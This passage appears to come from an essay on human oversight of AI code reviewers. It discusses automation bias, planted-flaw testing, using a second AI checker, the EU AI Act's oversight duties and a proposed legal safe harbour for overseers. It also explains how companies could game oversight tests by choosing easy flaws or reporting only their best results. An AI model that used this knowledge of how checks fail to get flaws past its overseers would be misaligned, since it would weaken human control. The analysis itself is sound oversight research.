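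Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that productivity targets can undermine them by rewarding quick acceptance. So a change that the manager holds for a good reason should not count against her targets. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template for planning oversight on an AI hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. The company should therefore name one person to oversee each change.

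### Adding a separate checker

A company can also add a second AI reviewer, preferably one built on a different model from the one that wrote the code. The second reviewer helps only to the extent that it catches flaws the first one misses. The company can test this by giving both reviewers the same 100 planted flaws. If both miss the same ten, the second reviewer adds nothing, but if each misses ten and their misses are unrelated, only about one flaw will get past both.

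Suppose the two reviewers have five of their ten misses in common. Together they would let through one of the manager's 20 defective changes each month, instead of two. But the second reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of the 931 sound changes that the first one left alone, which adds about 47 false alarms. Checking those at $50 each costs about $2,350. Having a person read all 933 unflagged changes would also prevent about one defect, but it would cost almost $47,000. The second AI is much cheaper, but it nearly doubles the number of false alarms, and the manager may start to dismiss them.

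People and AI systems may complement each other better than two AI systems do. *Philosophical Dispositions as Behavioral Constraints for AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) gave AI reviewers instructions based on philosophical outlooks and compared their findings with people's comments on the same code. The AI reviewers missed half of what people had found, but where people had left three or fewer comments, 82% of the AI findings were new. The paper concludes that these reviewers offer an additional perspective, not a "comprehensive safety net".

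### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these measures into legal duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text, developers must build these systems so that overseers can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias;
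- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output; and
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also make sure the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

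These duties only partly cover an AI's silence. Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Outside some policing and border uses, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the rule applies only when the system reports a match, so nobody has to check again when it fails to recognise someone.

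Developers must also document the system's expected accuracy, but a system can have high accuracy and still miss most defects. If 2% of changes are defective, a reviewer that never flags anything is 98% accurate even though it misses every defect. Logs kept for six months also won't help an overseer whose mistake is discovered after a year.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act because it expressly requires only developers to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though deployers control causes such as workload and training. They would read the two articles together, so that deployers must also raise awareness to the extent that they control the causes. This seems right, since a developer can't reduce the manager's 1,000 changes a month.

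They also worry that developers will treat the duty as a requirement to send a notice. They think the Act demands effective oversight, so developers should have to take steps that actually reduce the bias. They suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, although they doubt that legislators would require something so expensive for every high-risk system. Planting flaws in the release manager's own work would be a modest version of such a test. Overseers can also overcorrect, and a developer worried only about over-reliance could design a system that encourages people to reject good results, which would harm the deployer and the people affected.

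Proving automation bias afterwards is difficult because a single decision rarely reveals it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the records and times of decisions. If the release manager approved 40 unflagged changes in four minutes, an expert could conclude without a psychological test that she hadn't read them.

They also identify a loophole that affects first looks. The Act can exempt a system that is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review, and the developer decides whether the exemption applies. A company could avoid the oversight duties by having a person assess job applications before an AI checks them, even though the AI's silence might persuade her to drop a correct doubt. Bauer reports that the Commission's draft guidelines limit this avoidance, because adding a person does not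 take a system out of the high-risk category if she can't actually overturn its output.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Systems already in use when the duties begin will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

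The same law requires the Commission to issue guidelines on both articles, and those guidelines could specify how to measure miss rates. The law also weakened a duty that applies to ordinary AI systems such as the manager's reviewer. Companies in the EU must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A draft safe harbour

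American lawyers already have guidance that links checking to testing. Williams describes a 2024 opinion of the American Bar Association that lets a lawyer verify an AI's work less thoroughly if earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A safe harbour for overseers could develop that idea:

*An overseer who lets an item through because an AI checker raised no objection is not liable in damages, and her employer may not punish her, for a problem that the checker missed, if:*

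1. *a negative report showed that the checker had examined the item for that kind of problem;*
2. *she had passed on any relevant fact that she knew and the checker lacked;*
3. *her employer had tested the version in use on planted problems of that kind, including problems in work by the AI model that produced the item, and regularly read a random sample of unflagged items;*
4. *the results showed that reading every item of that type would cost more than the harm it would prevent, including harm to outsiders;*
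5. *she had done the checks that the law or her employer assigned to her, or had reported that she lacked the time or authority to do them; and*
6. *she knew of nothing that would have made a careful person look further.*

*She may rely on her employer's written statement that conditions 3 and 4 hold, unless she has reason to doubt it. This rule does not reduce anyone else's liability.*

The fifth condition protects an overseer who has too much to do, as long as she reports it. If being overloaded cost her that protection, an employer could remove it by giving her too much work. The statement about testing matters because she can't run the tests herself.

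Suppose the manager approves a change to the error page that customers see. The new page also displays other customers' addresses, and the leak costs customers $2 million. The AI reviewer examined every file, and its report listed exposed personal data among the problems it looked for. The month before, the same version had caught 90 of 100 planted flaws, including flaws in code by the model that wrote this change. That result puts the residual risk at no more than about 0.37%. The 300 unflagged changes that the company read over the past year contained no defects.

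For ordinary changes like this one, a defect costs $20,000 on average. Reading a change costs $50 and catches half of the remaining defects, which would prevent at most about $37 of harm. She had finished her assigned checks and had no reason to be suspicious, so the rule excuses her. The customers can still sue her employer as if the rule didn't exist.

In a second version of the case, the report lists the error page as "not examined", and the release system holds the change until someone reads that file. The manager has two free hours, but she overrides the hold without reading the file because she wants to finish before a deadline. The flaw, the AI's silence and the customers' losses are the same, but the rule no longer protects her. She can still argue that she took reasonable care, but the record of her override would make that hard to believe.

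A third version shows why the rule treats her separately from her employer. In it, the company falsely told her in writing that it had tested the reviewer. She keeps her protection if she had no reason to doubt the statement, and the statement becomes evidence against the company.

### Would the rule reward paperwork?

A sceptic could object that companies would collect documents instead of improving oversight. Williams cites *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify an AI tool's output. In his view, institutions that lack evidence about AI tools substitute policies, training and certificates, which create an illusion of diligence. Companies' public statements lend some support to this worry. Bell had researchers examine what 21 of Australia's largest listed companies reported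 about AI, and some of the companies had merely declared a commitment to responsible AI without explaining what it meant.

The objection isn't decisive, because the fourth condition depends on how well the reviewer performs in testing, not only on whether the company tested it. If the reviewer catches half of the planted flaws, the residual risk is about 1.1%, and a $50 reading prevents about $106 of harm. The overseer's employer then can't truthfully certify that reading is unnecessary, whatever policies it has on file.

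The company could still manipulate the results. It might plant easy flaws, choose careless readers for the sample or repeat the test until the reviewer does well. A reviewer that catches 85% of flaws on average has about a 10% chance of catching at least 90 out of 100. If the company runs ten such tests with different flaws and reports only the best, that chance rises to about 65%. An outsider should therefore choose the planted flaws, and the company should have to keep every result. A court should hold missing results against the company and not the manager, much as Yao suggests for missing logs.

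The rule would also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to test. Williams makes a similar complaint about guidance that tells legal aid programmes to track their AI tools' error rates themselves. He proposes shared benchmarks and software that organisations could use to run standard tests on their own material. These would help a small company test its AI with planted flaws, though it would still have to read its own sample. If it can't afford that, its overseers would have to rely on the ordinary standard of reasonable care. A company that releases only ten changes a month doesn't need the safe harbour, because one person can read them all in five hours.
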